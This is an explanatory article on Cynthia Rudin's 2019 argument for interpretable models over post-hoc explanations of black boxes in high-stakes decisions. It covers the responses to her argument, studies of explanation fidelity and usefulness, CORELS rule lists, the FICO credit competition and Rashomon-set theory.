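# Cynthia Rudin's "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models": the argument and the responses

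## The 2019 paper, its terms and its readers

In May 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in Nature Machine Intelligence. The paper discusses what happens when courts, hospitals and lenders rely on machine-learning models, which are procedures that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones. Rudin argues that nobody should make high-stakes decisions with a model that people cannot follow and then add an explanation afterwards. She argues that designers should instead build models that people can follow, and that in most of these settings they would lose little or no accuracy by doing so.

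### The terms

Rudin had already set out most of the vocabulary in a workshop version, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A model can meet only one of these conditions. Outsiders at least know the variables and mathematical form of a complicated model that has been published, but they may not even be able to run a simple secret one on test cases. Rudin's main example of the secret kind is COMPAS, a proprietary questionnaire-based tool used in US criminal justice to score a person's risk of reoffending, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it well enough if the company released it. Rudin adds that a vendor who wants to keep a formula secret has a reason to make it longer than necessary, because a rival could easily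 reconstruct a very short one.

An interpretable model is one whose designers have limited its form so that people in the field can follow how it reaches each prediction. The designers might cap the number of rules, or require that the predicted risk of default never fall as missed payments increase. A post-hoc explanation is created after training to account for a black box's predictions, usually with a second, simpler method.

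A loan application shows the difference. Rudin gives an example of a model that denies a loan if any one of three conditions holds:

- the credit history is too short and at least one past account went bad;
- at least four past accounts went bad;
- there is at least one recent delinquency, and a high percentage of the accounts are delinquent.

Take an applicant who missed a payment last month and is behind on most accounts. The third condition holds, and the model denies the loan. That condition is the whole reason. The applicant can check it against the bank's records, and if the recent delinquency turns out to be a clerical error, anyone can work out by hand whether the denial still stands. The full model might contain hundreds of such conditions and the lender would still need to show this applicant only one. (An approval takes longer to justify, because every condition has to fail. Rudin's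 example assumes that the lender has to justify only refusals.)

Now suppose the lender trains a neural network on the same columns. The network multiplies each column by learned weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats this over several layers until it produces one number, say a 71% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 50%. Printing out the weights would help nobody, so the lender fits a second model to the network's outputs and uses it to produce a sentence of the kind Rudin quotes from the credit business: people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. That may well be true of most applicants, but the second model played no part in the refusal. If the applicant corrects the clerical error, nobody can work out the new result from that sentence, and the lender has to run the network again.

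Rudin argues that what people can follow depends on the field, and so declines to define interpretability in general. For structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of past arrests, having few terms is often a good measure. Rudin cites a 1956 paper in which the psychologist George Miller reported that people can handle about seven items at once. That measure is useless for photographs, because a model that used only seven pixels would be no easier to understand. For images, Rudin and colleagues have built neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head, with similar parts of training pictures. Rudin counts these networks as interpretable because human experts explain their own identifications in much the same way. Interpretability also comes in degrees, from models in which a person can see how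 all the variables act together to models on which the designers have imposed a single light constraint. Rudin compares interpretability to accuracy, which the field measures in many ways without a single general definition.

This is a reasonable position, though it makes the thesis harder to refute. If a critic says that no interpretable model exists for some task, a defender can always reply that nobody has yet found the right notion of interpretability for that task. A definition also cannot settle whether doctors or birdwatchers can follow a network that compares image parts, because that depends on the people using it.

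The paper's scope is narrower than its title might suggest. Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and to troubleshooting, which means finding what is wrong with a model or its data. *Interpretable machine learning* (2022), a long survey of the field's open problems by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, keeps to the same two purposes. Even in high-stakes work, Rudin allows analysts to run a black box during development, for instance to learn how accurate a simpler model ought to be. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin also accepts black boxes where errors matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines an organ on a scan and a human fixes the line.

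Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit well into this scheme. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023), Rudin said that ChatGPT was a reason to want interpretability even for low-stakes uses, since people find it hard to control what they cannot inspect. Three years later, Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea" how to make such models interpretable, because nobody knows what "interpretable" would mean for them. The 2019 argument is therefore strongest for models that predict one outcome from a table of data, and most of the evidence about it comes from such models.

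### From manholes to Nature Machine Intelligence

Rudin came to the subject through troubleshooting. After finishing a doctorate, Rudin joined a Columbia University project with Con Edison, New York City's power company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. Rudin recalled to Quanta Magazine that about 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so each year. The messy data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records going back to the 1890s and results from a new inspection programme, and the tables did not fit together.

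Rudin first tried a black box, which she told AIhub was "a disaster" because the repairs it pointed to made no sense. The team then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers. One model relied on the number of neutral cables at a location. The engineers said that this feature did not belong in the model, and the team traced the problem to a flaw in the database. According to Rudin, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant improvements. The team's most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful features, developed over several such rounds.

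The gains came from better data, and a black box trained on the repaired data would presumably have shared many of them. The project does show that engineers who knew nothing about machine learning could spot a fault because they could read the model, and that this mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. But it is a single project, described by one of its own scientists. Still, it explains a part of Rudin's argument that readers can easily miss, which is that she sees the dataset as something analysts keep correcting and the model as one of the tools they use to correct it. Researchers who compare algorithms usually take the dataset as given and look for the algorithm that scores highest on it.

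Duke Magazine's 2022 profile, *Beyond AI's Black Box*, describes interpretable machine learning in the 2000s as a tiny field, with no section in the journals for Rudin's papers. When demand for transparency came, much of the effort went into explaining black boxes. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme in explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Rudin later attacked a chart in that document that plotted accuracy against interpretability. She dates the wave of work on explanation methods to around 2017.

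Rudin wrote the 2018 workshop paper in response to that wave and presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in a workshop on "Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning". In it, Rudin wrote that much of the recent work on explanation came from people who knew very little about interpretable models and whose goal was to produce a conference paper. For the article in the first volume of Nature Machine Intelligence, Rudin dropped "Please" from the title and added "and Use Interpretable Models Instead". The article is longer and also raises the possibility of legal mandates for interpretable models.

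### Reception

The paper has been very widely read. As of 1 February 2024, the citation index in exaly's *Cynthia Rudin* (2024) showed 3,231 citations for it, more than half of the 6,050 for the 54 Rudin papers it covers. That count is almost three years old, so the present figure must be higher. Rankless' *Cynthia Rudin*, a 2026 page built on the open database OpenAlex, gives about 10,100 indexed citations for Rudin's work as a whole. In exaly's *Top Articles*, the paper ranks first among everything that Nature Machine Intelligence has published. A 2020 paper on SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, ranks second with 2,869 citations. SHAP is a tool for explaining black boxes, the practice Rudin's paper attacks. Citations don't measure agreement, and many people cite Rudin to disagree.

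Rudin won several awards after the 2019 paper. The speaker's biography for *Many Good Models Leads To Amazing Things*, a talk she gave to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists the Squirrel AI Award of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (2022), a Guggenheim Fellowship (2022), the INFORMS data-mining prize (2024) and the John McCarthy Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (2025).

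Rudin's distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable" has had a more mixed reception. Some readers adopted it at once. Adrian Colyer, who summarized computer-science papers on his blog, posted a summary in October 2019 under the paper's title, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), and listed a sharper understanding of this difference as the first of two takeaways. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a recent article on medical AI, treats post-hoc explanation and interpretable design as "two fundamentally different paradigms", which is almost exactly Rudin's distinction.

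Other authors still group interpretable models and post-hoc explanations under one heading. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, counts 61 that used at least one XAI method. Of those 61, 23 used inherently interpretable models such as logistic regression or decision trees, which in Rudin's terms need no explaining. The reviewers found 11 more studies that used interpretable models but did not present this as explainability. Christoph Molnar's standard textbook, now in its third edition (2025), teaches interpretable models and post-hoc methods side by side. It is titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and its subtitle describes it as a guide to making black box models explainable, so it uses together the two terms that Rudin wants to keep apart.

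The field's vocabulary has changed more than its practice. Post-hoc methods dominate current clinical AI, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a review of models that predict infections after surgery, classes 62 of 98 as black boxes. For 15 of the 62, the developers did not specify how they had produced their explanations. Among the other 47, SHAP was the most common method, used for 27. Rudin would expect simpler models to do as well on this kind of prediction. Interpretable designs are harder to find for MRI scans, such as those used in brain tumour research. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found any form of explainability in only 18.8% of studies. Most of those relied on heat maps laid over the scan after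 the fact, and interpretable designs remained largely unexplored.

These reviews count published studies, which may differ from what hospitals use. Even so, the brain-tumour figure suggests that in some fields the usual alternative to an interpretable model is a black box with no explanation, and the debate over which kind of transparency is better does not reach the people who build such models. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that progress has been slow because it is "easier to poke at a black box than it is to replace it", and described the failure to convince explainability researchers as somewhat personal.

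People who write about the ethics of medical AI have not agreed either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether such systems must be explainable, and no trend towards one over six years.

Some of Rudin's critics defend post-hoc explanations as simplifications that can be useful even though they leave things out. Others hold that testing matters more than understanding. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of whether a model improves medical decisions. A third group doubts that simple models can always match the accuracy of complicated ones, and thinks that where they cannot, the less accurate predictions would harm patients or borrowers. Some researchers also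 question whether a model that people can follow in principle helps its users make better decisions.

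## Do explanations of a black box mislead?

### Why explanations "must be wrong"

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The explanation comes from a second model that people can follow. If this model matched the black box in every case, a lender could use it instead. So if the lender still needs the black box, the two models must differ in some cases, and the explanation is inaccurate in those cases.

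Rudin then supposes that the explanation model makes the same prediction as the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and people who receive the explanations cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that they cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

Rudin is more concerned that an explanation model can match a black box's predictions almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is the news organization ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of features) to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, Rudin writes, and may not depend on race beyond the correlation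 of race with age and criminal history. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship leaves errors, and a fitted model can use any correlated feature, including race, to make up for them. Rudin would call explanation models "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they show how predictions vary with features but not how the black box computed them.

The table below gives an invented example. The black box predicts an arrest for anyone with three or more past arrests and never uses age. Explanation A attributes the black box's predictions to age, while explanation B attributes them to past arrests but gets the threshold slightly wrong.

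| Person | Past arrests | Age | Black box: 3 or more past arrests | Explanation A: under 25 | Explanation B: 4 or more past arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22 | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 2 | 4 | 19 | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 3 | 7 | 24 | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 5 | 3 | 41 | arrest | no arrest | no arrest |
| 6 | 0 | 37 | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |
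| 7 | 1 | 52 | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |
| 8 | 2 | 30 | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |
| 9 | 0 | 45 | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |
| 10 | 1 | 28 | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |

Both explanations match the black box's predictions for nine of the ten people, all except person 5, but Explanation A gives all ten a false reason. If person 1 were told that youth was the reason, they might expect a better result at 26, but the black box would still predict an arrest.

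Rudin also objects that an explanation can be accurate but leave out so much that it makes no sense. Her example is the saliency map, a picture that marks which parts of an image most affected a model's output. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which Rudin considers misleading because a network that was always wrong could produce an equally convincing one.

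### What the argument does and does not prove

The argument proves that a simpler model cannot match the black box everywhere, but an explanation based on the simpler model can still be true for a particular person. For example, Rudin's lender shows a refused applicant a single condition, which is a true reason for the refusal even though it leaves out the rest of the model. The claim that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary also holds only for explanations of the whole model. Many post-hoc methods are local, meaning they describe the black box only near one case. Even if a local explanation matched the black box perfectly there, the lender would still need the black box for everyone else.

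Rudin takes 90% agreement to mean that a tenth of the explanations are incorrect. This inference fails too, because agreement measures how often the predictions match, which is very little evidence about the reasons behind them. In the table, the same 90% goes with ten false reasons in one column and a single mistake about a threshold in the other. This is not a defense of post-hoc explanations, since the true share of bad ones may be far above a tenth.

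Still, an applicant cannot check a black box's explanation by hand, and good explanations are hard to find. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites proofs that finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is typically NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. These proofs concern the worst case. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best interpretable model is also hard in the worst case but reports that researchers have done it on real datasets, so defenders of explanations can hope for similar success.

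Rudin grants that explanations can expose a bad model. She reports that Zech and colleagues noticed their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in the image and indicated the type of X-ray equipment. With an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", she writes, this would never have gone unnoticed. A map of the parts of an image a network uses cannot distinguish a husky from a flute, but it can show that the network is using a printed word. Still, Rudin's claim probably overstates what explanations can do. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. A map cannot pinpoint a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one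 machine.

### Explanations as idealizations

Some philosophers accept most of Rudin's description but reject her conclusion. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that post-hoc explanations compute something different from the black box and match it imperfectly. He argues that they can still give people significant understanding, because scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for this, is more accurate. But students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases.

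Fleisher's main example is LIME, a widely used post-hoc method. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, changing details such as salary and debt, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a weighted sum of features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and reports the features with the largest weights. The explanation treats all other features as if they had no influence. Fleisher regards this as the kind of deliberate simplification physicists use, since it directs attention to the features that would change the outcome. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

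LIME is also less likely than ProPublica's analysis to make the error in the table. ProPublica's model was fitted to data on real defendants, whose race, age and criminal history are correlated. LIME can change the age in a copy of a defendant's record while keeping the arrests the same, and the black box's prediction would not change.

The analogy with physics is incomplete, however, because physicists know when the ideal gas law fails. They can add correction terms and check that these matter little at low pressure. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, starts from this difference and contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. They later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

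Under Sullivan's test for telling an idealization from a deception, researchers first state what the explanation is for and justify the kind of simplification they use for that purpose. They then turn the explanation's aims into rules they can check by experiment, and find out whether users understand its limits. One of the two rules Sullivan discusses requires the explanation model to give the same output as the black box for every input. The other requires the black box's decision to stay the same when researchers remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

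In the invented table, both explanations fail the first rule because of person 5. Explanation B passes the second rule because it ignores age, and removing age does not change the black box's predictions. Explanation A fails it because it ignores past arrests, which the black box needs to make its predictions. This test is much closer to what Rudin means by faithfulness than any agreement rate.

LIME and SHAP do badly on Sullivan's test. She cites a 2019 comparison in which the best explanation method only approached 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower, so Rudin's 90% was optimistic. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the second rule directly, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature LIME and SHAP failed to show. This suggests that the two methods do not reliably satisfy the rule. She accepts that an explanation that is only probably right may be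 good enough for debugging.

So the philosophers' defence of post-hoc methods is limited. Fleisher claims only that no objection in principle rules these methods out, and he admits that successful uses may be rare at present. He also holds that a lender who cites low income to a loan applicant must be giving a reason that actually drove the decision. Rudin agrees, but they differ over whether a post-hoc method can ever supply such a reason.

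Oh's defence is limited to science, where a researcher can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. If the experiment supports the hypothesis, it matters little whether the explanation described the black box correctly. A borrower who has been refused a loan cannot test an explanation this way.

Hatherley and two other philosophers defend post-hoc explanations in medicine by comparing them with human explanations. Doctors often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on those reasons anyway. The philosophers argue that post-hoc explanations can help clinicians predict how a system's output would change with its input, and can support a decision when the clinicians also know how the system was built and tested. They concede that these explanations can be biased and can encourage people to trust a system too much, but reply that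 human explanations have the same faults and that hospitals can reduce the risk by making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

### Who chooses the explanation

The comparison with doctors assumes that whoever supplies the explanation wants it to be right. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging or research, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it usually has many plausible ones to choose from.

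Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in an income dataset. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve features, while another method ranked the ninth as most important. They then trained two different models on a diabetes dataset. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient for whom the predictions matched. On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

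The bank can also choose the reference group. SHAP takes the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction for a reference group, and divides it among the features. Suppose a model adds one point to a credit score for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000. SHAP reports that income lowers the applicant's score by 20 points if the reference group is all applicants, who average $50,000, but has no effect if the group is applicants from the same town, who average $30,000. Both statements are correct, and a bank that wants to avoid discussing income can choose the second. In a toy dataset, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another by changing only the reference group.

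A black box's owner can also manipulate its explanations outright. Many explanation methods run the model on altered copies of an applicant's data that resemble no real applicant, so the owner can make the model treat those copies differently without changing any actual decision. The protection that LIME gains by altering inputs is therefore weak against a dishonest owner. An examiner could detect some of this manipulation by querying the model, but Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with that access can ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

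Honest analysts also have too many explanations to choose from. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. They used several measures, the simplest of which was the share of top features that two explanations have in common (three out of five gives 0.6). In a separate study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite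 method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, because the methods measure different things. LIME gives the weights of a local linear model, and SHAP divides a prediction's difference from an average among the features. But the people in these interviews wanted to know which features mattered most, and on that question the explanations do conflict. Oh also cites a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. Methods designed for one specific question about the model were more reliable.

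Newer work suggests that the instability persists. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier fixed and grouped the values of one feature, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the condition, SHAP's explanation changed a great deal while the predicted class stayed the same. Grouping ages usually changed LIME's attributions to age no more than repeating an identical run did, but only because identical runs already varied so much. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats.

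### What explanations do for their users

An unfaithful explanation might still help people decide well. The strongest evidence for this is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two randomized experiments. All participants saw an AI's score for each image, and half also saw a heatmap, a type of saliency map. The outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. Those who saw only the score reached 88.6%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached 96.3%. The heatmap group also overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for the other group.

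In the other experiment, 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heatmaps, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy images without heatmaps and 77% with them.

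Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right than those without (82.1% against 72.4%), but overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. This was true of the factory workers but not the radiologists, yet Hatherley and colleagues quote the sentence as if it applied to clinicians. The drop may be chance, since the AI's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 50 images. Still, these figures look more like greater deference to an AI that was usually right than better scrutiny of it. Rudin is concerned with cases in which the model is wrong, and the heatmaps gave the radiologists no measurable help in those cases.

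The experiment also doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful. A radiologist can look at the spot marked on an X-ray and judge it directly, regardless of how the network used it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes a similar point in general terms and reanalyses two earlier studies of people who worked with an AI. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but did little for those judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already work out for themselves.

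Earlier studies had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which people trusted a system with empty explanations about as much as one with real ones. In a 2021 study, some teams did worse with explanations than without. A 2023 study found that explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept whatever the machine suggested, while another that year found that they can reduce such overreliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also reports both good and bad effects from explanations and displays of uncertainty.

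Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which makes persuasion easier. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among participants given neutral explanations and lower among those given persuasive ones. Explanations had a more favourable effect in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people without medical training who read radiology reports. The explanations reduced their errors both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, apparently by prompting them to check their own reasoning.

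The largest recent synthesis also gives some support to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the advantage was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding on explanations exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result is weak evidence about the credit and crime scores that Rudin has in mind.

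Krishna and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can also leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. This is evidence against any claim that readability alone protects a model's users. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's case for troubleshooting, where specialists such as the engineers at Con Edison have time to study the whole model.

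## Can an interpretable model be as accurate as a black box?

Lenders and hospitals accept black boxes mainly because they expect them to predict better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which leaves open that some problems have one. She makes a stronger claim about structured data with meaningful columns. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, she writes, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones. The complex models include deep neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the simpler ones include short lists of rules and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete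 black box, though she allowed that one might exist.

Rudin's main target is the chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, which showed accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. The chart wasn't based on data, and neither axis had units. She also asks which algorithms such a curve would compare. Comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair, for example. A comparison on a fixed dataset also leaves out the kind of improvement made in the power-grid project, where readable models helped the team get better data.

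These objections show that the chart is not evidence of a trade-off, but they don't rule one out. The idea of a trade-off has also persisted despite the criticism. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the field, accepts that more complex models are not inherently more accurate, but includes its own "tentative" trade-off chart.

### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed with her. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of who will be arrested within two years:

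1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences meets the condition in line 2, so the model predicts an arrest. If she were 24 with the same record, it would not predict one.

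Rudin reports that this model and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and true and false negatives on the Broward County data. That is a striking result for three rules, but it is little evidence about complicated models, since COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. CORELS also had the advantage of learning its rules from the same county's records. Random forests are the more relevant comparison, and Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists matched the accuracy of those too.

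Rudin does not want courts to adopt the three rules. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) print a version with slightly different ages and write that "we are not recommending using the model". They oppose basing any such decision on age and criminal history alone. They use the model to show that a court gains no accuracy by using a secret model, and that people can criticize a model they can read.

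CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where the error rate is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong. The analyst chooses λ, which is the accuracy they would give up to make the list one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules with 34% error scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of five rules with 33% error scores 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, so the shorter list wins.

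The search is hard because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with their length. 100 candidate rules can form about 970,000 ordered lists of three and about nine billion lists of five. CORELS avoids trying them all by proving that whole groups of lists cannot be the best. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.37, and CORELS reaches a list whose first two rules already misclassify 36% of all the people in the data. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules cannot undo those mistakes. Every list that begins this way must score at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, so CORELS discards them all. It can also reject any rule that covers too few people to offset its penalty of λ. When two partial lists cover the same people with the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one. On the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute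 and ended with a proof that no other list built from the candidate rules scores better on the training data.

Older decision tree methods such as CART add one condition at a time and then prune those that do not help, without searching for the best model. They may produce a tree with 200 conditions where five would do, according to Rudin, and an analyst who sees such a tree perform badly cannot tell whether the problem is trees in general or the algorithm that built this one. This is a good reason to distrust older comparisons that used CART as the interpretable model.

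Besides rule lists, interpretable models include scoring systems, in which people add up a few whole-number points. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, produces these systems. One of them uses five facts about a person to predict arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, and a total of two points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest.

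### The credit competition

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, with Google and several universities, ran a competition using people's credit histories. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Their model groups related features, such as those about late payments, gives each group a score and combines the scores.

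Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared this model with others on the same data. The number after each ± shows the variation across test samples.

| Model | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
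| The team's two-layer additive model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Sparse additive model with 11 features | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| Decision tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |

The seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds to compute. It is hard to argue from these numbers that this lender needs a neural network. They are also better evidence than most of Rudin's examples, because the organizers chose the data and did not expect an interpretable model to do well. But a variation of about two points could hide a real one-point difference in accuracy, which would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions for a lender with a million applicants.

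The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, the boosted trees' loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by 18%, compared with 2% for logistic regression and 1% for the two-layer additive model. In a correct explanation of the boosted trees, this estimate would therefore be very important, although other models predict default just as well while barely using it.

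### Why simple models might be accurate

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict a given dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The argument in the 2019 paper runs as follows:

1. A dataset is finite, so it could allow many nearly optimal models that make different predictions. Rudin "suspects" that this happens often, because very different algorithms tend to perform similarly.
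2. If the set of good models is large and varied enough, it "probably" contains some that simpler functions can approximate well.
3. The set can then contain those simpler functions too, so models that are both accurate and interpretable "often" exist.

This argument gives a reason to look for an interpretable model but doesn't guarantee finding one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) then tried to make it exact in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They prove that a large Rashomon set contains several simple models if a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss and every good complex model has a simple model close to it. They also work out an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% chance that the best simple model performs nearly as well as the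 best complex one.

The argument depends on whether each good complex model has a simple model close to it, because the simple models used in practice are not a random sample. Assuming that each one does already assumes much of the conclusion. The authors concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and datasets.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. An outcome is noisy if two people with identical records can still have different outcomes, as with reoffending or loan default. For example, if a model is wrong in 10% of cases and each recorded outcome is then flipped with a probability of 20%, the model will be wrong in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% of cases. The variance of its errors, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. With more variance, a model's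 results on the training data become a worse guide to new cases, and complicated models start to fit chance patterns. An analyst who tests on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of all possible models are good.

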